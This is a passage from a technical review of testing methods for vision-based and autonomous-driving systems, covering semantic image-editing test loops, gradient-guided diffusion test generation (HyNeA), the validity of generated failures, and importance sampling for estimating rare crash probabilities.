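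Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples from the green-light tests with the lowest scores and concluded that the automatic check was too strict, because the road and surrounding objects hadn't changed. But they note that the green light was not clearly visible in some of the original images. A system that doesn't accelerate in such a scene has not made an obvious mistake.

*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes changed the viewpoint significantly, which could make a car look closer or further away. Its developer, Qwen, lists less image drift among the improvements in the version SeFaR uses.

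### What pruning can miss

When the editor received a general instruction to change the weather on Mars, none of the edited images caused a failure. SeFaR's pruning rule meant the loop could have dropped weather, but the researchers tested specific kinds anyway, and dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests.

The general edits missed this because most of them came out as strong winds, which caused no failures. The result at the root of a tree therefore depends on what the editor tends to draw. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 weather edits had been dust storms. With a failure rate of 2.4%, the chance that all 50 would pass is

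$$(1 - 0.024)^{50} \approx 30\%$$

With equal numbers of dust storms, strong winds and sun glare, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about 0.03%. Both figures assume independent tests, but ten edits of the same photograph are not independent, so the real chance would probably be higher.

If 1,000 independent weather edits all pass, the usual upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate applies only to the editor's own mix of weather. The limit is 20 times as high, about 6%, for a kind of weather that makes up 5% of the mix, and there is no limit for a kind the editor never produces.

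A safer rule would test every known child of a concept before dropping it. At a failure rate of 2.4%, it takes about 124 independent tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This is practical for a tree with three kinds of weather, but the number of tests grows with the size of the tree. The rule also doesn't help with concepts nobody has listed. For example, the weather tree had no placeholder, so SeFaR could not have added fog to it.

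Mozumder and colleagues also found no failures from general edits to surface elements on Mars or, for four driving requirements, to the background. They left these branches out of the later tests, so any of them could contain a weakness like the one involving dust storms.

Pruning can also miss failures that need two changes at once. For example, a system might fail only when a dark truck appears in low light. If the original scene is bright and contains a light-coloured car, neither replacing the car with a dark truck nor dimming the light causes a failure on its own. A loop that tests these concepts separately and then drops both will never combine them.

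### Cause or correlate

A change that most failing images share may have nothing to do with the failures. Suppose the editor paints 600 of 1,000 cars blue, and the system fails on 10% of cars of every colour. Then 60% of the failing cars are blue, and "blue" is the largest cluster. To rule this out, a tester has to compare the failure rate of blue cars with that of other cars, which SeFaR's clustering algorithm can't do because it uses only failing pairs.

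Something like this seems to have happened in the driving example. The blue cluster covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SeFaR tested the colours separately, green cars failed 3.5 times as often as blue ones. If these failure rates also applied in the earlier round, and no car counted as both colours, the editor must have painted at least about eight times as many cars blue as green. The size of the blue cluster would then reflect the editor's bias towards blue more than the system's weaknesses.

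The next round provides much better evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. SeFaR applies the green edit and the blue edit to the same 100 images, so differences between the original scenes can't explain the gap between 39.7% and 11.3%. General background edits caused no failures under the same requirement, so passing an image through the editor does not by itself make this system accelerate.

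However, an edit can change more than the instruction asks for. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, point out that an editor told to change a car's colour can also redraw the background. Training an editor to avoid such side effects reduced unwanted pixel changes by only 8.4%. In SeFaR's tests, the green cars might also have a different shape or appear further away.

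A good control would have the editor repaint each car in its original colour, so that any failures would come from the repainting. Mozumder and colleagues don't report such a test. Another option is to recolour only the car's pixels with ordinary image software, which keeps its shape and position fixed.

Even if green does cause the failures, the reason is unclear. The network also has to learn to accelerate at green traffic lights, so it may associate green with accelerating. The lower failure rate for green trucks doesn't fit this explanation well, since a truck usually fills more of the image with green than a car does.

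### When the describing model is wrong

The describing model doesn't determine which tests fail, so its mistakes don't change the failure counts, but they do affect the explanation and the choice of the next edits. If it reports a change that didn't happen, SeFaR may waste a round on an irrelevant concept, but a low failure rate will expose the mistake. Overlooking a change is worse, because the concept may be left out of the next round. SeFaR keeps the failing images that aren't in its largest clusters, so an engineer could still find the pattern by hand.

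Models of this kind make both mistakes. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) asked several models to describe the differences between original and edited images. Qwen2.5-VL correctly named the main change in 38% of cases, and 58% of the differences it listed did not match any that people had noted. SeFaR's task is easier because its prompt specifies the concept to examine.

The error rate also depends on the type of change. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size, on *VDiff-Bench*, a multiple-choice test of image comparison. The model identified 86.5% of colour changes to single objects or regions, but only 21.8% of colour changes to the whole image and 8.5% of texture changes. When small models missed changes of this kind, they usually answered that the images were identical.

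If SeFaR's describing model has the same weakness, it will tend to attribute failures to visible objects and their colours. Suppose an edit turns a car blue and also smooths the road's texture, and the smoother road causes the failure. The model would probably report only the blue car. Turning more cars blue might not correct the mistake, because the editor could smooth the road again each time. A stronger describing model would help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 87.6% of the texture changes in the same test.

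## Steering an image generator with the tested model's own gradients: HyNeA

SeFaR has to make an edit and run the system under test to determine whether the edit matters. HyNeA instead uses the system's internal weights to calculate which changes to an image will push the system towards a chosen error. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) used HyNeA to change the answers of three image classifiers in every test. But a changed answer is only an error if the image still shows the same thing as before, and people who looked at a sample of HyNeA's images judged that about a fifth did not.

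### A new control network for every test

HyNeA generates images with a *diffusion model*. To train such a model, developers add random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. The trained network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. The models in this study work on a compressed version of the image, called a *latent*, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

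*ControlNet*, a widely used addition to diffusion models, lets users guide the drawing, for instance with a map of where the road and the cars should be. It freezes the original network and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. If F_j is a frozen layer, G_j its copy, c the control signal and γ the strength of the control, the output of layer j is

$$z_j = F_j(z_{j-1}) + \gamma\, G_j(z_{j-1} + c)$$

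The connections between the copy and the original start at zero, so the copy has no effect until training changes them. An ordinary ControlNet learns from a large set of images paired with control signals. A tester looking for unknown failures has no examples of them from which to build such pairs.

HyNeA therefore trains a new copy for each test, and the system under test provides the training signal:

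1. The diffusion model draws a starting image from random noise, for instance a pizza. The system under test has to recognise it.
2. The tester picks a wrong answer as the target.
3. The system's output on the image, such as its list of class scores, becomes the control signal. An extra layer reshapes this list to fit the latent.
4. The generator draws the image again, and HyNeA calculates a loss, a number that is lower the closer the image comes to what the tester wants.
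5. HyNeA calculates the *gradient*, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each weight of the copy. To do so, it works backwards through the system under test, the decoder and every denoising step. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.
6. The loop returns to step 3 until the system's answer changes.

For a classifier, the loss is

$$L = \lVert X' - X \rVert - \log p_t(X')$$

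where X is the starting image, X′ the new one and p_t the probability that the system assigns to the target answer. The first term is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel differences, and it keeps the new image close to the starting one. The second falls as the system becomes more convinced of the wrong answer. For an object detector, HyNeA averages the second term over the five most confident detections.

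Suppose the system gives "pie" a probability of 0.02 for the pizza image. Raising this to 0.5 lowers the second term by 3.22, from 3.91 to 0.69. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every value by only 0.01 would add 4.43 to the first term. This is more than the 3.22 saved, so HyNeA has to find changes that affect the system's answer more for their size.

### Fewer evaluations, but slower ones

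Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two black-box methods, which use only the system's outputs. One is Mimicry, which Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. It uses StyleGAN, an older type of image generator that represents an image in layers. The early layers control shape and the last ones control colour. Mimicry blends the layers of the starting image with those of an image from the class that the system ranks second, using a genetic search to look for the best blend.

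GIFTbench, the test framework in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), runs a genetic search on the latents of a diffusion model, with random noise as the mutation. Its score is the tested system's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any wrong class. If the best score hasn't improved, GIFTbench doubles the amount of noise.

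The table shows results for one of the three ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs), a network that recognises 40 facial attributes such as glasses or a smile, and the object detector YOLOv8, tested on generated street scenes. For YOLOv8, the third column shows the share of the top five detections whose class changed.

| System under test | Method | Answers changed | Evaluations per test | Seconds per test |
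|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 94 |
| | GIFTbench | 100% | 700 | 206 |
| | Mimicry | 82% | 2,498 | 109 |
| Facial attributes | HyNeA | 100% | 30 | 221 |
| | GIFTbench | 47% | 1,796 | 1,217 |
| | Mimicry | 1% | 2,673 | 52 |
| YOLOv8, driving | HyNeA | 100% | 6 | 113 |
| | GIFTbench | 72% | 232 | 175 |

A black-box search gets back only a few numbers for each image, so its next change is a guess. A gradient shows which way to adjust every weight at once. This is why HyNeA needed only about 6 evaluations per driving test, compared with 232 for GIFTbench.

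HyNeA cuts the number of evaluations much more than it cuts the running time. In the driving test, each evaluation took about 20 seconds with HyNeA and less than one second with GIFTbench, because HyNeA has to work backwards through the entire image-generation process, which also takes a lot of memory. On the ImageNet classifier in the table, HyNeA used about 1% of Mimicry's evaluations but 87% of its time.

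HyNeA also needs the tested system's weights to compute gradients, so a tester can't use it on a commercial model that only returns answers, like GPT-5-Chat in the car-interior tests, or on a compiled program, like the aircraft collision avoidance system. Mimicry and GIFTbench don't need the weights.

HyNeA can target a particular misclassification, so an engineer can use it to test whether a detector could mistake one class for another. In every ImageNet test, the classifier assigned HyNeA's final image to one of the two classes it had originally ranked highest. GIFTbench has no target class, and the same classifiers assigned its final images to a class outside the original top two at least 75% of the time.

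The 100% search failure rate is a poor measure of how good the systems are. All three ImageNet classifiers have this rate, although they are different networks. HyNeA starts from an image that the system gets right and keeps changing it until its answer changes, so the rate mostly shows that the optimiser works. As with a genetic search, importance weights can't turn the rate into a failure probability.

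### How many of the failures were real

Weissl and colleagues count a test as a failure when the system's answer changes. To check whether the images kept their original labels, they showed 44 of the ImageNet images to 20 people, in two groups of 11 and 9. Each person saw half of the images, said whether the original object was present, and rated how realistic the image looked.

| Method | Images shown | Label preserved | Realism (0 to 1) |
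|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 78.7% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 46.3% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 28.7% | 0.39 |

If these shares hold for all ImageNet tests, HyNeA's failure rate drops from 100% to about 79% and GIFTbench's from 100% to about 46%. Mimicry's rate drops from 82–95%, depending on the classifier, to 24–27%. Some of the remaining images may still be too unrealistic to be valid tests.

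The evidence for HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is fairly good, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.336, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The small number of images is a bigger problem, because if 16 of 20 images keep their label, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

GIFTbench's result comes from only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. Maryam and colleagues had tested the same two classes on a different classifier with many more images, and 68% of the failures kept their label when the search used its larger noise setting. HyNeA's real advantage over GIFTbench may therefore be much smaller than it looks in this comparison. Some of that advantage could also come from HyNeA's use of a newer diffusion model for ImageNet.

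Mimicry was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed to find images on the boundary between two classes, where a changed label is expected. In the earlier study of Mimicry, Weissl and colleagues found that people recognised the original class in only 18.8% of its ImageNet images.

The data from Maryam and colleagues show most clearly how a failure rate of 100% can shrink. Two people judged each image, and it counted as valid only if both assigned it to one of the possible classes. These are the results for the diffusion model with the larger noise setting:

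| Images | Reported failures | Valid | Valid, with label preserved | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 of 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 of 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 87 of 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 87 of 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas | 73 of 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Each row has a failure rate of 100%, but the share of real failures ranges from 4% to 86%. The lower figures may be somewhat too low, since images were also excluded when the two people disagreed about their validity, which is likely with tiny, blurred house numbers.

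Other generators also often produce invalid images. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people check images from five test generators. For house numbers, an average of 81% of the images were valid, but only 38% of those still showed the original digit. One generator, Sinvad, produced convincing house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. In most of its "errors", the classifier had correctly read a new digit.

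Nobody checked whether HyNeA's driving scenes and faces still matched their labels. For these images, Weissl and colleagues chose HyNeA's settings using the Fréchet Inception Distance, because it had correlated well with people's realism ratings on ImageNet (0.82). But this distance can't detect a changed label. If a car vanishes from a street scene, the image can still look realistic, and YOLOv8 would be right not to report the car.

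### Why the search favours wrong labels

A small share of changed labels can produce a large share of the reported failures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 variants of a pizza image, 20 of which no longer show a pizza, and the classifier is right 99% of the time. It makes about 10 real errors on the 980 pizzas. On the other 20 images, it nearly always answers correctly with something other than pizza, and the oracle counts those answers as failures. About two thirds of the reported failures are therefore invalid, and they come from only 2% of the images.

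With a classifier that is right only 90% of the time, the invalid share would be about 16%. The problem therefore gets worse as the system under test improves. A perfect classifier would have no real failures, but HyNeA could still reach a failure rate of 100% by changing every pizza image into an image of something else.

The 1,000 variants in this example are random, whereas an optimiser searches for the 20. A good classifier's confidence in "pizza" falls as the pizza disappears, so its gradient can steer the generator towards removing the pizza.

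The pixel term in HyNeA's loss makes it harder to paint over large objects but does little to protect small ones. In the example with 256 by 256 pixels, painting over a distant car of 13 by 13 pixels, with an average change of 0.2 per value, would add about 4.5 to the loss. The barely visible change to the whole image adds almost the same amount, although the difference between the two changes is crucial for a driving system.

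The facial-attribute test has a similar weakness. The diffusion model generates a face without instructions, the system under test labels its attributes, and HyNeA then tries to reverse one of these labels. Weissl and colleagues describe this as making the attribute appear or disappear. If HyNeA really removes a person's glasses and the system then predicts no glasses, the system is correct. The original label may also have been wrong, in which case the test counts a correction as a failure.

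A search can exploit defects in the generator as well. GIFTbench's diffusion model expects a latent of 16,384 random numbers with a variance of 1. The sum of their squares is then 16,384 on average, with a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{2 \times 16{,}384} \approx 181$$

so 99% of ordinary latents stay below about 16,800. An increase in variance of less than 3% is enough to push a typical latent past this limit. GIFTbench adds noise in every round, and Weissl and colleagues calculate that more than half of its latents were outside the normal range after the number of rounds it used in their tests. The decoder often draws such latents badly. Since the score doesn't penalise this, a garbled image that confuses the classifier counts as a success.

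### Checking the images

Human review is the most direct remedy, and a random sample is enough to correct the total. If 79 of 100 randomly chosen failures keep their label, the true share is probably within about 8 percentage points of 79%. This takes little work compared with staging photographs, as the car-interior study did to check its rendered scenes. But review comes after the search, so it can't recover the computing time spent on invalid images. People also disagree about unclear images, as the kappa of 0.336 shows.

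To enforce realism during the search, a tester could raise the weight of the realism term in the loss, which HyNeA weights equally with its other term. This would also rule out useful tests, such as a change from day to night, which alters nearly every pixel without removing any cars. Smaller adjustments per step help somewhat, but in HyNeA's ImageNet tests very small ones took up to 20 minutes per image and didn't improve the images further.

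Another approach is to discard doubtful tests before the system under test sees them. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, published in October 2026, do this for vision-language models. Their tool changes an image, the text that goes with it, or both, and then applies three filters:

- The image filter requires the new image to resemble the original, according to a separate image-recognition model.
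- The text filter uses a language model to check that the old and new wording imply each other.
- The pair filter checks, where this makes sense, that a caption which matched the image still does. It can't do this for open questions, because the similarity between a question and an image says nothing about the answer.

Each filter removed between 70% and 77% of the variants whose correct answer had changed, but also between 9% and 16% of the good ones. To see which failures were real, Duan and colleagues had another vision-language model judge, before seeing the tested model's output, whether the correct answer was still the same. This judge confirmed 71.8% of the reported failures without filters and 81.6% with all three. For variants that changed only the image or only the text, the filters also raised the number of confirmed failures from 46 to 55 per 1,000 calls to the tested model.

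The remaining errors are concentrated among the reported failures, as in the pizza example. Of the image variants that passed the image filter, 4.6% had a changed answer. Of the reported failures in which only the image had changed, the judge did not confirm 8% to 14%. The judge also makes mistakes, although human annotators agreed with about 89% to 95% of the failures it confirmed.

These filters would probably do worse inside a loop like HyNeA's. VLTest makes its variants in a fixed order, so it doesn't search for images that a filter wrongly accepts. An optimiser would favour any image that passes the filter and changes the system's answer, even if the filter should have rejected it. Automatic checks can have large gaps even when images aren't optimised to pass them. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that look for images unlike the training data. The validators agreed with people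 78% of the time overall, but on ImageNet they accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, and SeFaR's precondition check, which does look at the content, also let invalid tests through.

A filter can also discard real failures. For their filter, Duan and colleagues chose an image model from a different family than the ones inside two of the systems they tested, so that it wouldn't share those systems' weaknesses. For driving scenes, a tester could use a second detector to check that the car is still there. If both detectors miss dark cars in low light, the filter will discard the scenes that show this failure. Keeping the car's pixels fixed and letting HyNeA change only the surroundings would avoid this, but the search could then no longer find failures caused by the car's appearance.

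## Estimating a rare crash probability with an adaptively trained sampler

HyNeA and the genetic searches don't provide the test probabilities that importance weights need. A loop can provide them if it draws its tests from a known distribution and uses feedback only to adjust that distribution. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses such a loop to estimate how often a simulated car crashes because its camera system misses the car ahead. The estimated crash probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per braking manoeuvre, far too low to measure by direct simulation.

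### A model of the detector's errors

The system under test combines a simple brake controller with the obstacle detector YOLOv3, a neural network trained on real traffic photographs from KITTI. The system drives in the simulator CARLA, whose rendered images differ so much from photographs that the detector's errors in simulation may not match its errors on a real road.

Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore replace the detector with a *perception error model*. This model takes an object's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden, rather than an image. It outputs the probability that YOLO would detect the object, and the simulator then randomly marks the car ahead as detected with that probability. The researchers trained the model on YOLO's results for 37,498 labelled objects in KITTI.

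The simulator no longer has to render images, which would increase its computation about tenfold. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes error models as a promising way to make simulations more realistic with little computation. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, built an error model into adaptive stress testing, but used it to search for likely failures.

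In the braking test, two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h. The front car later stops abruptly, and the test car brakes hard if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A run has 100 time steps of 0.05 seconds. If d_t is the distance between the cars at step t, in metres, the score is

$$r = \min_t \,(d_t - 2)$$

and a negative score counts as a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy derive this score from a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the distance must always be at least 2 metres".

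A single missed detection is rarely dangerous, because the next image arrives a twentieth of a second later. If the detector missed 1% of images independently, and only a full second of misses (20 images) caused a crash, the crash probability would be 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. In the actual experiment, 10,000 direct simulations produced no crash, so by the rule of three, the crash probability is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion tests without a failure.

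### Weighting whole runs

The loop makes crashes more common by drawing detections and misses from a proposal distribution, then corrects for this with importance weights. Here the weight belongs to a whole run. If p(τ) is the probability of a run τ under the error model and q(τ) its probability under the proposal, the crash probability is

$$P = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ crashes}\} = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ crashes}\}$$

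The right-hand sum is an average over runs drawn from q, where each crash has the value p/q and every other run has the value zero. A tester can therefore estimate P by drawing N runs from q and averaging their values. As with single scenes, this works only if q(τ) is above zero for every crash that can occur in use. Otherwise, the sum omits the crashes that q never produces.

In the braking test, only the detector's output is random, so the weight is a product with one factor per time step. With a_t for the output (detected or missed) and s_t for the state of the simulation, it is

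$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

For example, if the error model misses the car 2% of the time and the proposal misses it 50% of the time, each miss multiplies the weight by 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and each detection multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96.

An ideal proposal would draw only crashes, each in proportion to its probability under the error model. Every run would then have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the right answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing P, but a loop can approach it.

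### Training the sampler

The proposal is a small neural network that takes the distance between the cars and outputs a detection probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy first train it to copy the error model, using 100 simulations. The loop then runs ten rounds of these steps:

1. Draw 100 runs from the current proposal.
2. Sort them by score and set a threshold that keeps only the most dangerous 5% or fewer.
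3. Refit the network so that it becomes more likely to produce the detections and misses in the runs it kept.

The threshold tightens as the runs become more dangerous. One round might keep runs in which the cars came within 7 metres of each other, and a later round only those within 4 metres. These intermediate thresholds are necessary because the first batch will almost certainly contain no crashes to learn from. Once crashes are common enough, the threshold stays at the crash limit and the loop keeps every crash.

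This is a form of the *cross-entropy method*, named after the quantity that the refitting step minimises. Runs that are likely under the error model get more weight in that step, since otherwise the network could learn to miss the car all the time. The weights can differ so much that a single run determines the result, so Innes and Ramamoorthy raise them to the power of 0.1. For two runs with weights of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹², this reduces the ratio from ten billion to ten. They do this only in training, and the final estimate uses the full weights.

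After the tenth round, the researchers freeze the proposal, draw 100 fresh runs and calculate the estimate from these alone. They need fresh runs because a run's weight is correct only if q is the distribution that produced it. If a system fails 1% of the time, a first batch of 100 ordinary runs might contain one failure. After training, half of the proposal's runs fail, so a typical failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Giving this weight to the old failure would produce an estimate of 0.02%, fifty times too low.

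A tester can reuse the training runs by giving each the weight from its own round, as Delecki and colleagues do in their 2024 study of failure probabilities. In the braking test, this would add many early runs that produced few or no crashes. The tester might also be tempted to report whichever round had the most plausible result, which would introduce a bias that the weights can't correct.

### More crashes, worse estimate

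For comparison, Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried a naive proposal that misses the car half the time, whatever the distance. The estimates and standard errors come from ten repetitions of each method:

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | |
| Naive proposal | 100 | 77 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
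| Naive proposal | 1,000 | 748 | 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 100 | 52 | 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.83 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive proposal also needed about 1,100 training runs, so comparing it with 1,000 naive runs is fairer than comparing it with 100. The naive estimate is lower by a factor of about 10³³ with 100 runs, and still lower by a factor of about 10²⁹ with 1,000. Both estimators are nevertheless unbiased, because both proposals give every possible crash a positive probability.

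A simplified example shows how an unbiased estimator can be this far off. Suppose a crash requires the detector to miss the car in ten particular images out of 100, and it misses the car in each image with probability 2%. The crash probability is then 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. Under a proposal that sets the miss probability to 100% in those ten images and 50% in each of the other 90, every run crashes.

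The coin tosses have no effect on the crash, but they change the weight. A typical run has 45 misses and 45 detections in the other images, which multiply its weight by

$$0.04^{45} \times 1.96^{45} \approx 2 \times 10^{-50}$$

The estimate from a typical run is therefore about 50 orders of magnitude too low. The estimator is still unbiased, because each toss multiplies the weight by (0.04 + 1.96) / 2 = 1 on average. But about 99% of the average weight comes from runs with at most five misses in the 90 images, which occur only about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ runs.

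The adaptive proposal learned to lower the detection rate only when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter. At safe distances, it kept the rate between 98% and 99.9%, as in the error model. Its average crash was about 10⁶⁹ times as likely under the error model as the average crash from 100 naive runs. The naive proposal's higher search failure rate, 77% against 52%, is therefore no evidence that its estimate is good.

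Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^L runs. For a rare event, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proposal is from the distribution of failures that occur in use. In the coin example, L is about 53.6, so a tester would need around 2 × 10²³ runs.

### Misleading standard errors

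With 100 runs, the naive proposal's standard error is 18% of its estimate, compared with 76% for the adaptive proposal. A tester who trusted these figures would choose the naive estimate, which is wrong by 33 orders of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that judging an estimate by its standard error in this way is unreliable in general. The standard error is calculated from the same runs as the estimate, so if the runs that matter most are missing, both will be too small.

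They suggest checking instead what share of the total weight comes from the single heaviest run. If the share is large, the sample is too small. A similar check raises doubts about the adaptive estimate too. Its standard error across ten repetitions was 76%, which means that one repetition must have supplied more than 60% of their combined total. The estimate is probably accurate to within about an order of magnitude at best, and the true value could well be higher.

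Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the experiment with two other scores. One averages the distances over time and gave an estimate of 6.76 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the other smooths the minimum and gave 2.01 × 10⁻¹⁵. These results are somewhat reassuring, but all three experiments used the same error model and the same type of proposal, so they could have missed the same crashes. Direct simulation can't check the estimates, because it would produce one crash in about 200 trillion runs.

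Delecki and colleagues chose easier problems, with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so that ten million direct simulations could supply a reference value. In one problem, a controller has to keep a pendulum from falling left or right. A cross-entropy method that did not use the pendulum's state learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, though they looked precise because they varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. A proposal that used the state found both kinds of fall, and its estimates were only 4% too low.

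Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that such errors can go unnoticed. For example, suppose a lane-keeping system fails if a normally distributed sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations to the right or 3 to the left. The failure probability is about 0.138%, nearly all of it from errors to the left. A proposal centred 4 standard deviations to the right will almost never draw a failure on the left. With 10,000 runs, it would give an estimate of about 0.0032%, which is 44 times too low, with an apparent standard error of only about 2% of that estimate.

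### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

One protection is to draw some of the tests from the operating distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α from the trained proposal and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half. If Z̄ is the average weighted result and V its sample variance, the failure probability satisfies, with confidence 1 − β,

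$$P \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

This limit holds for any number of independent runs, even if the trained proposal misses a whole kind of failure. It holds only if the proposal stays fixed while the tester draws those runs, which is another reason to separate training from estimation.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, their 99.9999% confidence upper limit on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for direct simulation and a true value of about 1.37%. In a car-following test with a failure probability of 0.845%, their limit also approached the true value faster than the limit from direct simulation.

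The method is much less useful for very rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 8.6/N, whereas direct simulation gives a limit of 3/N if no failures occur. Certifying a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs with direct simulation and at least 1.7 × 10¹⁵ with the mixture. The mixture guards against overlooked failures by testing ordinary conditions, so it can't rule them out faster than direct simulation does.

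To do better, a tester has to assume something about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to find a region that contains all failures, then estimate the probability of that region, which is an upper limit on the failure probability. Their guarantee requires that increasing any input of a failing test gives another failing test. This seems plausible for missed detections in the braking test, since an extra miss would be unlikely to prevent a crash. It would not hold for the taxiing aircraft, which left the taxiway only when it crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes.

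### What the error model leaves out

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the simulated detector. Innes and Ramamoorthy's error model has a ROC-AUC of 0.777, so given one object that YOLO found and one that it missed, the model assigns the found object the higher detection probability 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels leave out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road, which also affect a camera.

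The model can't produce false positives either. In this test, braking for an object that isn't there would probably prevent a crash, but in traffic it could cause a collision with the car behind.

Small errors in the model compound over a chain of misses. If a crash requires ten misses and the model's probability for each is 1% instead of the true 2%, the estimate will be too low by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

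A more serious problem is that the simulator draws each miss independently, given the positions of the cars. Innes and Ramamoorthy say they rely on the model being well calibrated, so that objects with a predicted detection rate of 98% are detected 98% of the time. But calibration on single images doesn't ensure that the probability of several misses in a row is right. Suppose the detector misses the car in 90% of images on the 1% of drives with low sun, and in 1% of images on all other drives. A model that doesn't take the sun into account would be perfectly calibrated if it predicted a miss rate of 1.89% throughout. Independent draws at that rate would give a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for ten misses in a row, whereas the true probability is about 0.35%.

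*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections at nearby times are highly correlated. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception systems, treats the connection between single-image errors and dangerous sequences as a separate step, which can differ between driving conditions. The braking study has no such step, so its estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is almost certainly far too low for a real car, where a single cause could make the detector miss the same vehicle for a whole second.

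Newer error models fill some of these gaps. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained one, *EMPERROR*, that produces false positives and errors that affect several objects at once. By searching for harmful but plausible errors, they raised a driving planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This figure again comes from a search, so it is not an estimate of crash probability. Correlations between objects also differ from correlations over time.

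### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Other researchers apply importance sampling to the behaviour of traffic. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, removing uneventful moments from the training data so that the network learned only from critical ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group. At each step, this method multiplies the probability of every manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, estimated with a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. Only the most dangerous vehicle then changes its behaviour. The others drive normally and contribute a factor of 1 to the weight, so the weights vary less than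 those of the naive braking proposal.

Liu and colleagues say that the chosen vehicle's behaviour mixes ordinary driving with dangerous manoeuvres. The ordinary part is essential because an automated car may crash in a situation that a human would handle easily. The published formula omits this part. Taken literally, the formula would give ordinary manoeuvres a probability of zero, which would violate the condition for an unbiased estimate.

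*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a test of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe. The test ran about 3,500 simulated laps in 936 hours of computing and estimated a crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulated human drivers had crashed at 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, close to the real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed it.

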